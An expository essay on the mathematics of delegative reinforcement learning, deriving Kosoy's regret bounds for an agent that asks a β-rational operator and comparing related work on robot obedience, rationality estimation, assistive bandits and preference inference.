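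A long list of hypotheses can require many questions, even though doubling the list adds only 0.69 nats to the logarithm. Because t must be greater than N³, t^(2/3) is greater than N², and the cap always allows more than N² questions. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave an example where a long list does require many questions in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about the imitation paper. One of N hypotheses about a person is correct, and the agent faces N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one decision, all the wrong hypotheses imply that the agent should take the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong hypothesis implies that the correct action would be catastrophic. The agent can't tell these cases apart, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions then grows in proportion to N, or to 1 divided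 by the prior probability of the correct hypothesis.

Kosoy replied with a sketch of another rule, for a choice between two actions with hypotheses that make definite predictions. The designer assumes that the truth has a prior probability of at least d, and that malign hypotheses, which might recommend something catastrophic, have a total probability of at most m. The agent first discards every hypothesis with a prior below d. It then acts only if one action's support exceeds the other's by more than m, or if no surviving hypothesis supports the other action. Otherwise it asks. Each answer roughly halves the surviving probability until only about m is left. After that, each answer eliminates at least one of the remaining hypotheses, which number at most about m/d. The total number of questions is of the order of log(1/m) + m/d, so a long list of hypotheses requires many questions only if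 much of it is malign.

Christiano accepted this for people whose choices contain no randomness, and expected the number to grow like (m/d)² for people whose choices do. He still worried that m/d itself could well be 2^100 or more. The 2017 theorem does not distinguish between benign and malign hypotheses. It avoids the difficulty by letting the horizon outgrow any fixed list of hypotheses.

### When the agent drops the truth

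Step 3 lets the agent take what Kosoy calls calculated risks, but the agent might drop the true hypothesis. Step 3 also undermines the entropy argument, which is valid only if the agent's beliefs are the correct probabilities given everything it has observed. Once the agent has set a small probability to 0, its beliefs no longer meet that condition.

Kosoy solves this by analysing an imaginary run with an extra signal, which reveals the true hypothesis whenever its probability falls to the cut-off. If the probability of hypothesis 4 falls to the cut-off and no signal comes, the agent can infer that hypothesis 4 is false. Bayes' rule then requires setting its probability to 0, so the entropy argument holds exactly in the imaginary run.

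The real run differs from the imaginary one only if the signal would have gone off at some point. Each time the agent drops a hypothesis, there is at most a t^(-1/3) chance that it is the true one, and the agent can drop at most N − 1 hypotheses before only one is left. The probability of ever dropping the true hypothesis is therefore at most (N − 1)t^(-1/3). Since utility lies between 0 and 1, the substitution adds at most this much to the average regret.

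In the example, at a horizon of a million, the bound is 5 per cent and the actual probability is about 1.5 per cent. Nearly all of that probability comes from runs in which the operator takes the idle action twice at the start. With a thousand hypotheses, the bound is still about 10 per cent at a horizon of 10^12.

Strictly speaking, the cap on delegations applies only to the imaginary run, because nothing limits how often an agent delegates once it has discarded the true hypothesis. The corresponding result in Kosoy's 2019 paper therefore bounds the probability of exceeding a given number of delegations and includes a term for that case.

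The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* handles unlikely models less drastically. It ranks the models by probability and uses a model if its probability is at least α times the total probability of that model and those ranked above it. It selects from the full list again each round, so an excluded model can return. The designer has to estimate the true model's prior probability and should set α a few orders of magnitude below it.

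### Why the agent need not follow this rule

The five steps prove that the class is learnable, so by Kosoy's proposition about Bayesian agents, a Bayes-optimal policy learns it too. An agent therefore needs neither the cut-off nor the threshold. It delegates when the expected benefit of the answer exceeds the expected loss from the operator's mistakes.

Hutter proved an earlier form of this proposition, for agents without an operator, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. He showed that if some policy's average reward approaches the optimum in every environment on a list, the Bayes-optimal policy's does too. His proof also applies to agents with an operator because, from the agent's point of view, delegating is another action and the operator is part of the environment. Hutter also showed that no other policy can do at least as well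 as the Bayes-optimal one in every environment and better in at least one.

The Bayes-optimal policy can be far better than the five steps at the same horizon. One example keeps the six hypotheses but gives the operator a β of only t^0.7. At a horizon of a million, this operator takes the rewarding action 50.4 per cent of the time and the idle one 49.6 per cent, and ε is 0.63 of a reward. After one answer, an agent following the five steps knows that the operator's choice is not fatal, and it expects to lose 0.496 of a reward by repeating that choice. This is less than ε, so the agent repeats the choice forever and on average loses about half of the value. An agent that instead delegates the first 100,000 rounds and then repeats the operator's more frequent choice loses about 5 per cent. The Bayes-optimal policy's average loss over the six hypotheses is at most that.

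This doesn't contradict the theorem, because for this operator ε falls as the horizon grows, even when measured in rewards. But it drops below half a reward only at a horizon of about a billion, and below a tenth of a reward only at 10^30.

The explicit cap on questions doesn't apply to an agent that follows the Bayes-optimal policy, and the proposition limits only that agent's regret. A designer who wants few questions can add a penalty for each one, which the theorem allows. If the penalty is a fixed fraction of a reward, the discounted share of rounds that the agent delegates is at most its regret divided by that fraction, so this share also tends to 0.

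Computing the exact Bayes-optimal action is infeasible for most problems. Hutter's formula for the best action alternates between maximising over actions and averaging over observations until the end of the agent's life. With four options and two possible observations per round, 20 rounds produce about 10^18 histories. An approximation is enough for learning if its average utility under the prior approaches the optimum as the horizon grows. The five steps are also hard to compute, since finding V and Q in step 4 requires an optimal plan for every hypothesis on the list.

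## Adding up the loss, and how fast rationality must grow

The five-step rule limits the agent's expected loss when it acts alone and the number of times it is likely to delegate. Kosoy's 2017 essay derives a regret bound from these limits by adding up the losses over the whole run. The condition that β must grow faster than t^(2/3) follows from this sum.

### From single losses to regret

The regret of any policy is the discounted sum of the expected losses of its actions:

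regret = Σ e^(-n/t) × (expected loss of the action on round n), for n = 0, 1, 2, …

A wrong action lowers the best utility the agent can still reach by the loss V − Q. The loss on round n is a share of the value that remains from that round onwards. This remaining value is e^(-n/t) of the total, so the loss on round n is weighted by e^(-n/t).

Suppose the horizon is 1,000 and the agent wastes the first ten rounds on an idle action before switching to the best one. It incurs ten losses of about 0.001, so its regret is about 0.01. If it instead acts perfectly until round 500 and then enters a trap where every reward is 0, it incurs one loss of 1, weighted by 0.61, so its regret is 0.61. The later rounds add nothing, because no action in the trap is better than any other.

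On rounds when the agent acts alone, its average loss is below the threshold ε. The weights add up to at most 1 + t, so these rounds contribute at most (1 + t)ε in total. This step relies on the imaginary run, where the agent's beliefs are correct, so the loss it expects equals the loss it incurs on average.

### The price of a question

On a delegated round, the probability that a β-rational operator takes an action with loss L is at most e^(-βL), so that action adds at most L × e^(-βL) to the expected loss. The table shows this product for β = 1,000.

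| Loss L of the mistake | Highest probability allowed | Contribution to the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 90% | 0.00009 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 0.00037 |
| 0.01 | 0.0045% | 0.00000045 |
| 1 | below 10^-434 | negligible |

The operator may often make small mistakes, but these lose little, and large mistakes are too rare to add much. The product of a mistake's loss L and the bound e^(−βL) on its probability is greatest at L = 1/β, where it equals 1/(eβ). With |A| actions, the expected loss per question is therefore at most |A|/(eβ), or about 0.0011 for three actions and β = 1,000.

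### Balancing the two losses

The expected number of questions is at most a constant divided by β²ε². Multiplying this by the price of a question, which is proportional to 1/β, gives a loss from delegating of order 1/(β³ε²). Leaving out constants, the total loss is

tε + 1/(β³ε²)

Halving ε halves the loss from acting alone but quadruples the loss from asking. The total loss is smallest when its derivative, t − 2/(β³ε³), is zero. This gives ε = (2/t)^(1/3)/β, which is of order β^(-1) t^(-1/3), as in Kosoy's rule. The total loss is then about 1.9 · t^(2/3)/β, which tends to 0 if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

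A reader commenting under the essay gets the same result by comparing exponents. If the threshold is β^(-1) t^(-1/x), with x still to be chosen, the agent loses about t^(1 − 1/x)/β by acting alone for about t rounds. It also delegates about t^(2/x) times and loses about 1/β each time, which adds about t^(2/x)/β. The larger exponent determines how fast the total grows, and it is smallest when the two are equal. Setting 1 − 1/x = 2/x gives x = 3, and both exponents are then 2/3. With x = 2, the agent would delegate on the order of t times and lose about t/β. With x = 4, it would delegate only about √t times but lose about t^(3/4)/β by acting on poor information.

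### The full bound

With the constants restored, Kosoy's bound for a list of N hypotheses is

average regret ≤ [1 + 1/t + 8|A|³ ln N / (e(1 − 1/e)²)] · t^(2/3)/β + (N − 1) · t^(-1/3)

In the square brackets, 1 + 1/t comes from the agent acting alone and the fraction comes from asking the operator. The last term covers the runs in which the agent discards the true hypothesis. As with the cap on questions, the bound for any single hypothesis is N times larger.

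The theorem covers countable lists of hypotheses. Such a list is a learnable class if there is a single function β(t), growing faster than t^(2/3), such that the operator in every hypothesis is β-rational for that hypothesis. A hypothesis may specify a different environment for each horizon. Kosoy allowed this to accommodate environments containing other agents whose horizons also lengthen. Extending the result from finite to countable lists loses the explicit rate.

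*Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* gives the same bound under its looser definition of rationality, plus one extra term that tends to 0 as the horizon grows. The growth condition stays the same.

If each question also carries a penalty of F rewards, it adds F/t to the normalised loss, and the penalties together add at most a constant times F · t^(-1/3). This total still tends to zero if F grows with the horizon t, provided that F grows more slowly than t^(1/3).

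### Five rates of growth

The table applies the bound to five rates of growth. The last column gives the horizon at which the bound on average regret falls below 1, for three actions and six hypotheses. Regret cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is useless.

| β | Main term, t^(2/3)/β | The same as a total over the horizon | Does the bound guarantee vanishing regret? | Below 1 in the example from |
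|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at every horizon | grows like t^(2/3) | t^(5/3) | No | never |
| t^(1/2) | grows like t^(1/6) | t^(7/6) | No | never |
| t^(2/3) | stays constant | t | No | never |
| t^0.8 | shrinks like t^(-0.13) | t^0.87 | Yes, very slowly | about 10^19 |
| t | shrinks like t^(-1/3) | t^(2/3) | Yes | 48 million |

In the third row the bound approaches 357. A large multiple of t^(2/3) would still give a useful bound, although the theorem doesn't apply. With β = 10,000 · t^(2/3), for example, the bound approaches 0.036, so the agent loses less than 4 per cent of the value on average at long horizons.

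Kosoy later described the 2017 result as a bound of O(n^(2/3)) in the usual scaling for online learning. That description matches the last row and holds only if β grows at least as fast as t. If the operator barely meets the growth condition, the total loss is almost linear. Kosoy's 2019 bound of t^(3/4) is larger than t^(2/3), but it doesn't require the operator to become more rational as the horizon lengthens.

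Increasing β beyond t makes the main term smaller, but the term for discarding the truth stays at (N − 1) · t^(-1/3). By then the agent hardly needs to learn anything, because delegating every round loses at most (1 + t) · |A|/(eβ), which tends to 0 whenever β grows faster than t. The theorem is therefore most useful for operators whose β grows at a rate between t^(2/3) and t, who are good enough to learn from but may be too careless to make every decision.

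### The bound in numbers

For three actions and six hypotheses, the fraction in the square brackets is about 356. With β = t, the bound on average regret is therefore about 362 · t^(-1/3). Acting alone contributes about 1 to the coefficient, discarding the true hypothesis about 5, and asking the operator the remaining 356.

| Horizon t | Bound on average regret | Bound for any single hypothesis |
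|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 3.6 | 22 |
| 10^8 | 0.78 | 4.7 |
| 10^9 | 0.36 | 2.2 |
| 10^12 | 0.036 | 0.22 |

The average bound is useless for horizons below about 48 million rounds, and the bound for a single hypothesis is useless below about 10 billion. If each round took one second, 10 billion rounds would last more than 300 years. Longer lists of hypotheses require much longer horizons. With a thousand hypotheses and three actions, the horizon must exceed 10^22 rounds before the formula guarantees a regret below 0.1 under every hypothesis.

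In the earlier example with six hypotheses, β = 2t and a horizon of a million, the agent's regret is about 1.5 per cent, far below the bound of 1.84.

Some of this gap comes from the constants. Kosoy wanted the rate and didn't tune the rule for any particular case. If the designer multiplies both the threshold ε and the cut-off for discarding hypotheses by 4.9, the cap on questions falls by a factor of 24, but the agent acts on weaker evidence and is more likely to discard the true hypothesis. For β = t, the same proof then gives an average bound of about 44 · t^(-1/3), with the same exponent as before. This bound falls below 1 at a horizon of about 87,000, and the bound for a single hypothesis becomes useful at about 19 million instead of 10 billion.

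### A familiar exponent

Total regret of order T^(2/3) over T rounds is common in online learning when the learner has to accept extra loss to get information. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) studies problems in which taking one action may reveal the loss another would have caused. It represents the actions as points in a graph, with an arrow from each action to those whose losses it reveals. The lowest total regret that any algorithm can guarantee grows like √T for strongly observable graphs, T^(2/3) for weakly observable ones, and T for unobservable ones.

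A graph is weakly observable if the learner can find out every action's loss, but at least one action doesn't reveal its own loss and only particular other actions do. The extra exploration raises total regret from √T to T^(2/3), as *Nearly Linear-Time Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Weakly Observable Graph Bandits* (2026) explains. Kosoy's agent similarly has to delegate to find out what is worth doing, because its own actions never reveal a reward.

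*Online Learning with Feedback Graphs Without the Graphs* (2016) derives the T^(2/3) rate from almost the same sum as Kosoy's. The learner first tries K actions at random until it has estimated their costs to within ε, which takes about K/ε² rounds. It then repeats the action that looked best, losing at most about ε per round. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total loss is K/ε² + εT, and the best ε is (K/T)^(1/3). With eight actions and a million rounds, ε is 0.02, so the learner explores for 20,000 rounds and then loses another 20,000 units of reward because its estimates are imprecise. Alon and colleagues' lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

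Which of the two rates applies depends on how much reward the learner must give up to get information. According to *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023), a learner that may have to give up a constant amount per round has a total regret of order n^(2/3) over n rounds in the worst case. If the amount is at most proportional to the learner's current error in estimating the best action, and so falls as the learner improves, total regret is of order √n. With β = t, asking the operator a question loses up to |A|/e rewards, or 1.1 for three actions, and this loss doesn't fall as the agent learns.

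These lower bounds concern other problems, but it is easy to construct a delegation problem with the same difficulty. Suppose that β = t, that two good actions differ in reward by t^(-1/3), and that the operator wastes a fixed share of rounds on a third action that earns nothing. At a horizon of a million, the good actions differ by 0.01. The agent needs on the order of 10,000 questions to tell them apart, and it loses a fraction of a reward on each. If it guesses instead and is wrong, it loses about 10,000 rewards. Either way, the loss is of order t^(2/3).

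### Is two-thirds necessary?

The essay proves that growth faster than t^(2/3) is enough. It proves no lower bound, so a slower rate might also be enough. The estimates below are rough original calculations, not published results.

In the example with one fatal, one idle and one rewarding action, β can grow more slowly. The worst operator allowed takes the rewarding action only about 1 + β/t times as often as the idle one, so the agent needs on the order of (t/β)² questions to detect the difference. Each question adds at most about 1/t to the loss, because the operator almost never takes the fatal action. The total loss is therefore of order t/β², which tends to 0 if β grows faster than √t. If β grows more slowly than √t, even t questions are too few to find the rewarding action, and the agent has no other evidence.

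For example, β = t^0.6 grows too slowly for the theorem to apply. Over a horizon of 10^12 rounds, the agent needs to ask on the order of 4 billion questions, which reduce the value by about 0.4 per cent.

The example is easy because its mistakes either cause almost no loss or almost never happen. Suppose we replace the fatal action with a detour that earns nothing for t/β rounds and then returns the agent to where it was. Its loss is about 1/β, so the operator may take it 37 per cent as often as the best action, which means taking it on about 16 per cent of questions. The operator's actions during a detour provide no information, so each question uses up a fraction of t/β rounds on average. Only about β questions, up to a constant factor, fit within the horizon.

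The agent still needs on the order of (t/β)² questions to tell the idle action from the rewarding one, so β must be much larger than (t/β)². This means β³ must grow faster than t², or β faster than t^(2/3). With the slower growth β = t^0.6 and a horizon of 10^12, a detour lasts about 63,000 rounds. The agent has time for about 100 million questions but needs billions, so it can do little better than guess between the two actions. In one of the two cases, it loses about half the value or more.

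If this calculation is right, nobody can weaken the growth condition without restricting the environments or the operators. The detour combines the two worst cases in Kosoy's proof, since taking it is the most damaging kind of mistake, with a loss of 1/β, and the operator's choice between the other two actions is barely informative.

However, the length of the detour changes with the horizon. Kosoy's theorem allows environments that change in this way, but many applications don't need them. In a fixed environment with finitely many states, a mistake at a long horizon loses either a fixed share of the value or at most a fixed number of rewards. The count for the three-action example suggests that, in these fixed environments, it is enough for rationality to grow faster than √t.

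### People and longer horizons

A person doesn't become more careful just because a machine plans further ahead. For passing mistakes, this is a weak objection to the theorem, because a person who applies a softmax with a constant parameter to the next reward already has a β proportional to t.

The objection is much stronger for lasting harm. Suppose a round lasts a minute and the horizon is a year, or 525,600 rounds. With β = t^0.7, the operator's β is about 10,100, and the probability of an action that destroys all future value must be below 10^-4,387. No person or equipment is that reliable. Even someone who makes a fatal slip only once in a billion choices has a β of at most about 21. In the example with three actions and six hypotheses, the bound for such an operator exceeds 1 at every horizon.

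Part of this demand comes from describing the operator with a single number, β. It has to be large for the operator's choices to reveal small differences in value, and a large β also makes fatal errors exponentially rare. The proof can limit the number of questions under a much weaker condition: mistakes with a loss above 1/β are at most 37 per cent as likely as the most likely action, and smaller mistakes obey the original condition. The rarity of large mistakes affects only the loss from each question.

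Suppose instead that the operator makes a fatal slip with probability q per question and otherwise chooses as β requires. The loss per question rises by at most q, and the bound on average regret rises by q times the cap on questions, or about 323 · t^(2/3) · q in the example. This increase vanishes as t grows if q falls faster than t^(-2/3). At a horizon of a year, t^(2/3) is about 6,500, so a slip rate of one in a billion adds only 0.002 to the bound. This modification of the proof isn't in the essay.

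People can reach such rates by repeating a decision. Suppose the operator makes the same decision several times independently and acts only when k decisions in a row agree. This raises the relative frequency of each mistake to the power k, so β is multiplied by k. Someone who slips once in a thousand choices would need more than 1,400 agreeing decisions to reach a β of 10,100, but only three to reduce the slip rate to one in a billion. As the horizon grows, the number of decisions needed for the weaker condition grows only like the logarithm of t.

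Repetition works only if the slips are independent. If the operator misunderstands the situation, all three decisions may be wrong. The weaker condition also doesn't fully answer the objection, because q still has to fall as the horizon lengthens. The pair of environments with one unknown fatal action showed this.

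## Operators whose rationality is unknown, misjudged or changing

No designer will know an operator's β exactly. But β-rationality is a minimum standard, so the growth theorem requires only a lower bound on the true β that grows faster than t^(2/3) as a function of the horizon t.

However, β affects Kosoy's five-step rule in two places. It sets the threshold ε, below which the agent acts alone, and it shapes each hypothesis's description of the operator, which the agent uses to interpret answers. A floor is enough to set the threshold but not to interpret answers, because it doesn't determine how probable any particular answer is.

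### The wrong threshold

Suppose the hypotheses describe the operator correctly, but the designer computes the threshold from an assumed value b instead of the true β, so that ε = 1/(b · t^(1/3)). Kosoy's essay doesn't work out the consequences, but they follow from her proof with small changes.

If b is too low, the threshold is too high, and the agent accepts larger losses when it acts alone. The cap on questions still holds, because a β-rational operator is also b-rational for every smaller b. If b is too high, the threshold is too low, and the agent asks even when little is at stake. The guaranteed information per answer is then lower than the designer expects by a factor of (b/β)², so the cap on questions rises by the same factor.

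The table shows the main term of the regret bound for three actions and six hypotheses, in multiples of t^(2/3)/β.

| Assumed value b | Bound the designer computes | Bound that actually holds |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of β | 3,570 | 366 |
| Equal to β | 357 | 357 |
| Ten times β | 36 | 35,600 |

If a designer underestimates the operator's rationality by a factor of ten, the calculated regret bound is needlessly pessimistic, but the bound that actually holds is barely worse than it would be with the correct value. Overestimating rationality by the same factor makes the calculated bound about a thousand times smaller than the one that holds.

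Assuming the wrong growth rate for β can remove the guarantee. Suppose β is t^0.8, which meets the growth condition, but the designer assumes it is t. The loss from asking is then at most of order t^(2/3) · t²/t^2.4, or about t^0.27, and this bound grows with the horizon. If the designer instead assumed t^0.7, the bound would still shrink, though very slowly.

### Misread answers

Errors in describing the operator have a different effect. Suppose again that, in the example with one rewarding, one idle and one fatal action, the operator never takes the fatal action and the horizon is a million. A good operator takes the rewarding action 88 per cent of the time and a poor one 55 per cent. The agent follows the five steps but may mistake one operator for the other.

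| Actual operator | Operator the agent assumes | Average number of questions | Runs in which the agent settles on the idle action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 2.8 | 1.5% |
| Good | Poor | 20 | below 10^-12 |
| Poor | Poor | 136 | 4.7% |
| Poor | Good | 6.3 | 38% |

An agent that underestimates the operator's rationality asks 17 unnecessary questions and so loses about two rewards out of a million. An agent that overestimates it stops asking after about six questions and loses everything in more than a third of runs. It has no reason to start asking again, because it has deleted the true hypothesis. The amount of evidence it requires grows only slowly with the horizon, and at a horizon of 10^12 it still settles on the idle action in 27 per cent of runs.

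If the operator chooses between the two harmless actions at random, the answers contain no information about which is better. An agent that assumes the operator is good still commits to one of them after 6.5 questions on average, and it chooses the worse one half the time at every horizon.

### Rationality as one more unknown

The designer can avoid choosing a single rationality level by listing several operators for each combination of environment and reward. Listing both the good and the poor operator gives the example 12 hypotheses instead of six. The agent now needs five identical answers at the start before it acts alone, because two would be unsurprising from a poor operator. Mixed answers raise the probability that the operator is poor, and the agent keeps asking. A poor operator starts with five idle actions in a row in less than 2 per cent of runs.

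The longer list is a relatively small drawback. Going from six to 12 hypotheses raises the cap on questions by 39 per cent and the minimum horizon for the rule from 216 to 1,728. Ten levels of rationality would need 60 hypotheses and a horizon above 216,000. The larger drawback is that one floor has to hold for every operator on the list. Here the floor falls from 2t to 0.2t, which makes the main term of the regret bound ten times larger even if the actual operator is the good one.

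Each hypothesis may also describe an operator who changes, since the operator's choice probabilities can depend on the entire history. An agent could therefore learn that its operator becomes careless after long shifts. The operator's good hours do not improve the theorem's bound, because it depends only on the floor.

### When the assumed level makes no difference

Some agents don't need to get the operator's rationality level right. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order each round and decides whether to follow it. The reward is a weighted sum of the chosen action's features, and only the human knows the weights. The human picks orders by a softmax rule, in which β measures noise and is therefore the reciprocal of the β used here. Each round is independent of the last, so there are no traps.

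The robot with the best expected reward averages the weights over its current beliefs and takes the action that is best for that average. It never does worse in expectation than a robot that obeys blindly, and the two behave identically only if the human always gives the best order. Noisier humans leave the robot more room to improve on blind obedience in the long run, but it takes longer to learn from them.

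A second robot uses the maximum-likelihood estimate of the weights, meaning the weights that make the past orders most probable. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot takes the same actions whatever level of rationality it assumes. Softmax choice probabilities depend on the rewards multiplied by the level of rationality, so an error in the level only rescales the estimated weights. Suppose a person orders coffee 88 times and tea 12 times. The robot estimates that coffee is worth 1 more than tea if it assumes a level of 2, and 0.5 more if it assumes a level of 4. It makes coffee in both cases.

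The robot that averages over its beliefs isn't robust in this way, because its prior doesn't rescale. Suppose it starts with a 90 per cent probability that the person prefers tea, and the person orders coffee once. If it assumes that people order what they prefer 95 per cent of the time, its probability for coffee rises to 68 per cent and it makes coffee. If it assumes the figure is 80 per cent, the probability rises only to 31 per cent and it makes tea.

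Milli and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the maximum-likelihood robot even though it isn't optimal. The maximum-likelihood estimate gives the best guess about what to do without the right β, but a delegating agent must also decide whether to ask. That decision depends on how sure the agent is and how much it could lose, and both depend on β. Milli and colleagues' robot never faces this decision because it receives an order every round without having to ask.

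Their robot is also much less robust to a mistake about what people care about. In simulations with ten actions, a maximum-likelihood robot that lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blind obedience. Irrelevant extra features made it more obedient than necessary, but it still did better than blind obedience. Missing features can be detected because the maximum-likelihood robot should follow almost any first order, refusing only if no set of feature weights could make that order the best one. Milli and colleagues therefore have the robot obey for the first ten rounds and check whether it would have followed each order had it come first. If it would have refused too many, it stays obedient permanently. This version did better than the original when features were missing and equally well when none were.

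### Measuring rationality

In reward learning, many researchers set β to 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) tested whether measuring β is worth the effort. Simulated people moved around grids of coloured squares, and a robot had to infer how much each colour was worth. In a calibration phase, the people gave five pieces of feedback on each of four reward functions that the robot already knew, and the robot chose the β that fitted best. It then used that β and five further pieces of feedback to infer an unknown reward function.

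When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β led to much lower regret than the default of 1 and did about as well as the true value. As in the examples above, overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If a person never errs, the true reward function has the highest likelihood at any assumed β, so a low guess only makes the robot less sure. If the person gives up 0.5 of value by mistake, that choice has a probability of at most e^(-0.5β) under the true reward function. This is 37 per cent for an assumed β of 2 and 0.005 per cent for an assumed β of 20. At the higher value, a single such mistake could push the true reward function below the cut-off in Kosoy's rule.

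These results don't contradict the robustness theorem. Ghosal and colleagues' robot averages over a fixed grid of 1,000 reward functions, so it can't compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards.

They also tested people with systematic biases, which no value of β describes correctly. Fitting β helped when people were short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moments of an experience, but the robot often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias. It didn't help when people overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The best-fitting β varied between reward functions, so a value measured on one task didn't apply to the next.

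The most informative kind of question also depends on β. Demonstrations, in which the person chooses among all actions at every step, were the most informative when the person was careful. With a noisy person, it was better to ask for a comparison between two options, which removes many of the uninformative choices such a person could make. A delegated decision resembles one step of a demonstration, since Kosoy's operator chooses from the complete list of actions. An agent with a noisy operator might therefore learn faster if it could offer a choice between two options.

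Ghosal and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with seven people, using slippery controls that made demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but mattered less for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was largest when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit would be in other settings.

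Even good calibration doesn't provide the floor that the theorem requires. A fitted β describes typical behaviour, whereas the floor has to hold in the operator's worst moments and for the rarest mistakes. If an operator gives 20 calibration answers with no fatal choices, this rules out only fatal slip rates above about 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, which corresponds to a β of about 1.8. Showing by testing alone that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion answers without a fatal choice.

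### Operators who are still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) considers a person who, unlike those described so far, has to find out what they want. The person faces several options, called arms, with unknown average rewards. On each round, the person suggests an arm, the robot pulls that arm or another one, and the person sees the reward. The robot sees only the suggestions.

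If the person already knows the best arm and suggests it more often than any other, the robot can pull whichever arm the person has suggested most often, and its total expected loss stays finite however long it continues. For two arms that differ in reward by 1, with suggestion frequencies f and g, the loss is at most 1/(√f − √g)². This bound is about 2.8 for frequencies of 88 and 12 per cent, and about 200 for 55 and 45 per cent.

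The same robot can fail with a person who is learning. Suppose the person always suggests whichever arm has given the best rewards so far. If the better arm gives poor rewards at first, the person switches to the other one. Once the robot also settles on that arm, neither tries the better arm again, and the loss grows in proportion to time. Chan and colleagues fix this by having the robot try every arm now and then, at a decreasing rate, whatever the person suggests. These trials improve the person's estimates, so the average loss per round tends to zero for any person who most often suggests the arm with the best record.

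How well a person performs alone is a poor guide to how useful they are to the robot. A person who repeats an arm after a reward and switches after a failure keeps returning to bad arms when acting alone, and has linear regret. But when rewards are either 0 or 1, the robot can infer exactly what the last pull earned from each suggestion, so it can run any bandit algorithm. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, this person's regret with the robot's help was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided strategy.

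Chan and colleagues also prove that the robot cannot perform well unless the suggestions contain enough information about which arm is best. Across the 12 strategies they compared, more information in the first five suggestions went with lower regret (a correlation of −0.82). Kosoy's β measures how much value a person's choices lose, but not how much information they contain about the best arm. A person who switches after every failure isn't β-rational for any β.

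The next table shows how much the robot's help raised or lowered the reward in those 50 rounds. In the last column, the robot wrongly assumed that the person already knew the best arm and made only random mistakes.

| How the person learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best arm so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a reward, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
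| Picks each arm with the probability that it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours promising but uncertain arms, with noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, having a robot that wrongly treated learning as noise was worse than having no robot. Even a robot with the right model slightly harmed the near-optimal learner, and Chan and colleagues attribute this harm to their approximate training method.

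One of their variants is very close to delegation, because on each round the robot either pulls an arm itself or lets the person choose. The trained robot first tried the arms evenly so that the person could learn, then let the person choose for a while, and finally repeated the arm it had identified. Kosoy's agent has no reason for the first phase because her operator already knows everything. When the operator is still learning, an agent that acts alone first can make the operator's later choices more valuable, provided that no arm is a trap.

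These learners are simulated, their choices have no lasting effects, and real people may not follow any of the five strategies. A follow-up, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), works towards modelling more complex human behaviour. In its setting, the robot can observe which class of reward each arm gives, so it only has to learn how the person values those classes.

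Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the theory to environments with several states, but their predictor only watches. They define two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner's total regret over T rounds grows more slowly than T. The other kind chooses by applying a softmax with a fixed β to its current reward estimates, which converge to the true rewards.

A predictor that observes a no-regret learner can find good actions but not the full reward function. If there is only one state, the predictor can always recommend the learner's previous action, and its regret is then at most the learner's plus 1. With several states, it can recommend the last action the learner took in the same state, and the extra loss is at most the number of states. It cannot recover the full reward function because a learner may choose the same action forever both when that action is the only good one and when all actions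 are equally good. The learner behaves identically in the two cases, so any predictor's total error about the rewards grows in proportion to T in at least one of them.

The predictor can learn more from a softmax learner, because it occasionally takes every action. The predictor counts how often the learner has taken each action and converts the frequencies into rewards by inverting the softmax formula. If the learner's total error grows like √T, the predictor's grows like √T times a logarithmic factor. The bound gets worse when some actions are rare, and it excludes the rounds before the learner has tried every action. The predictor could therefore take a long time to learn how bad a highly rational learner's least favourite action is.

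This method takes β as given. If the predictor assumes twice the true β, it infers reward differences half as large as the real ones, and more data won't correct the error. The predictor still ranks the actions correctly, as Milli and colleagues' maximum-likelihood robot does, but its total error about the rewards grows in proportion to T.

Both kinds of learner can still fall into traps, because a predictor that copies a person who has to guess between untried actions incurs the same losses as that person.

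### Preferences or mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent cannot learn an operator's rationality from behaviour without starting from some assumption about it. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. They suppose that an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

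Any reward function at all is compatible with this behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, three simple explanations fit every possible person:

- The person has no preferences and acts out of fixed habit.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do, and fails perfectly.

An agent that can't rule out any reward function has no safe policy. Whatever it does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible regret.

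The usual remedy is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the three explanations above are among the simplest, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. The true explanation must also specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't even use simplicity to distinguish a person's real goals from their opposites.

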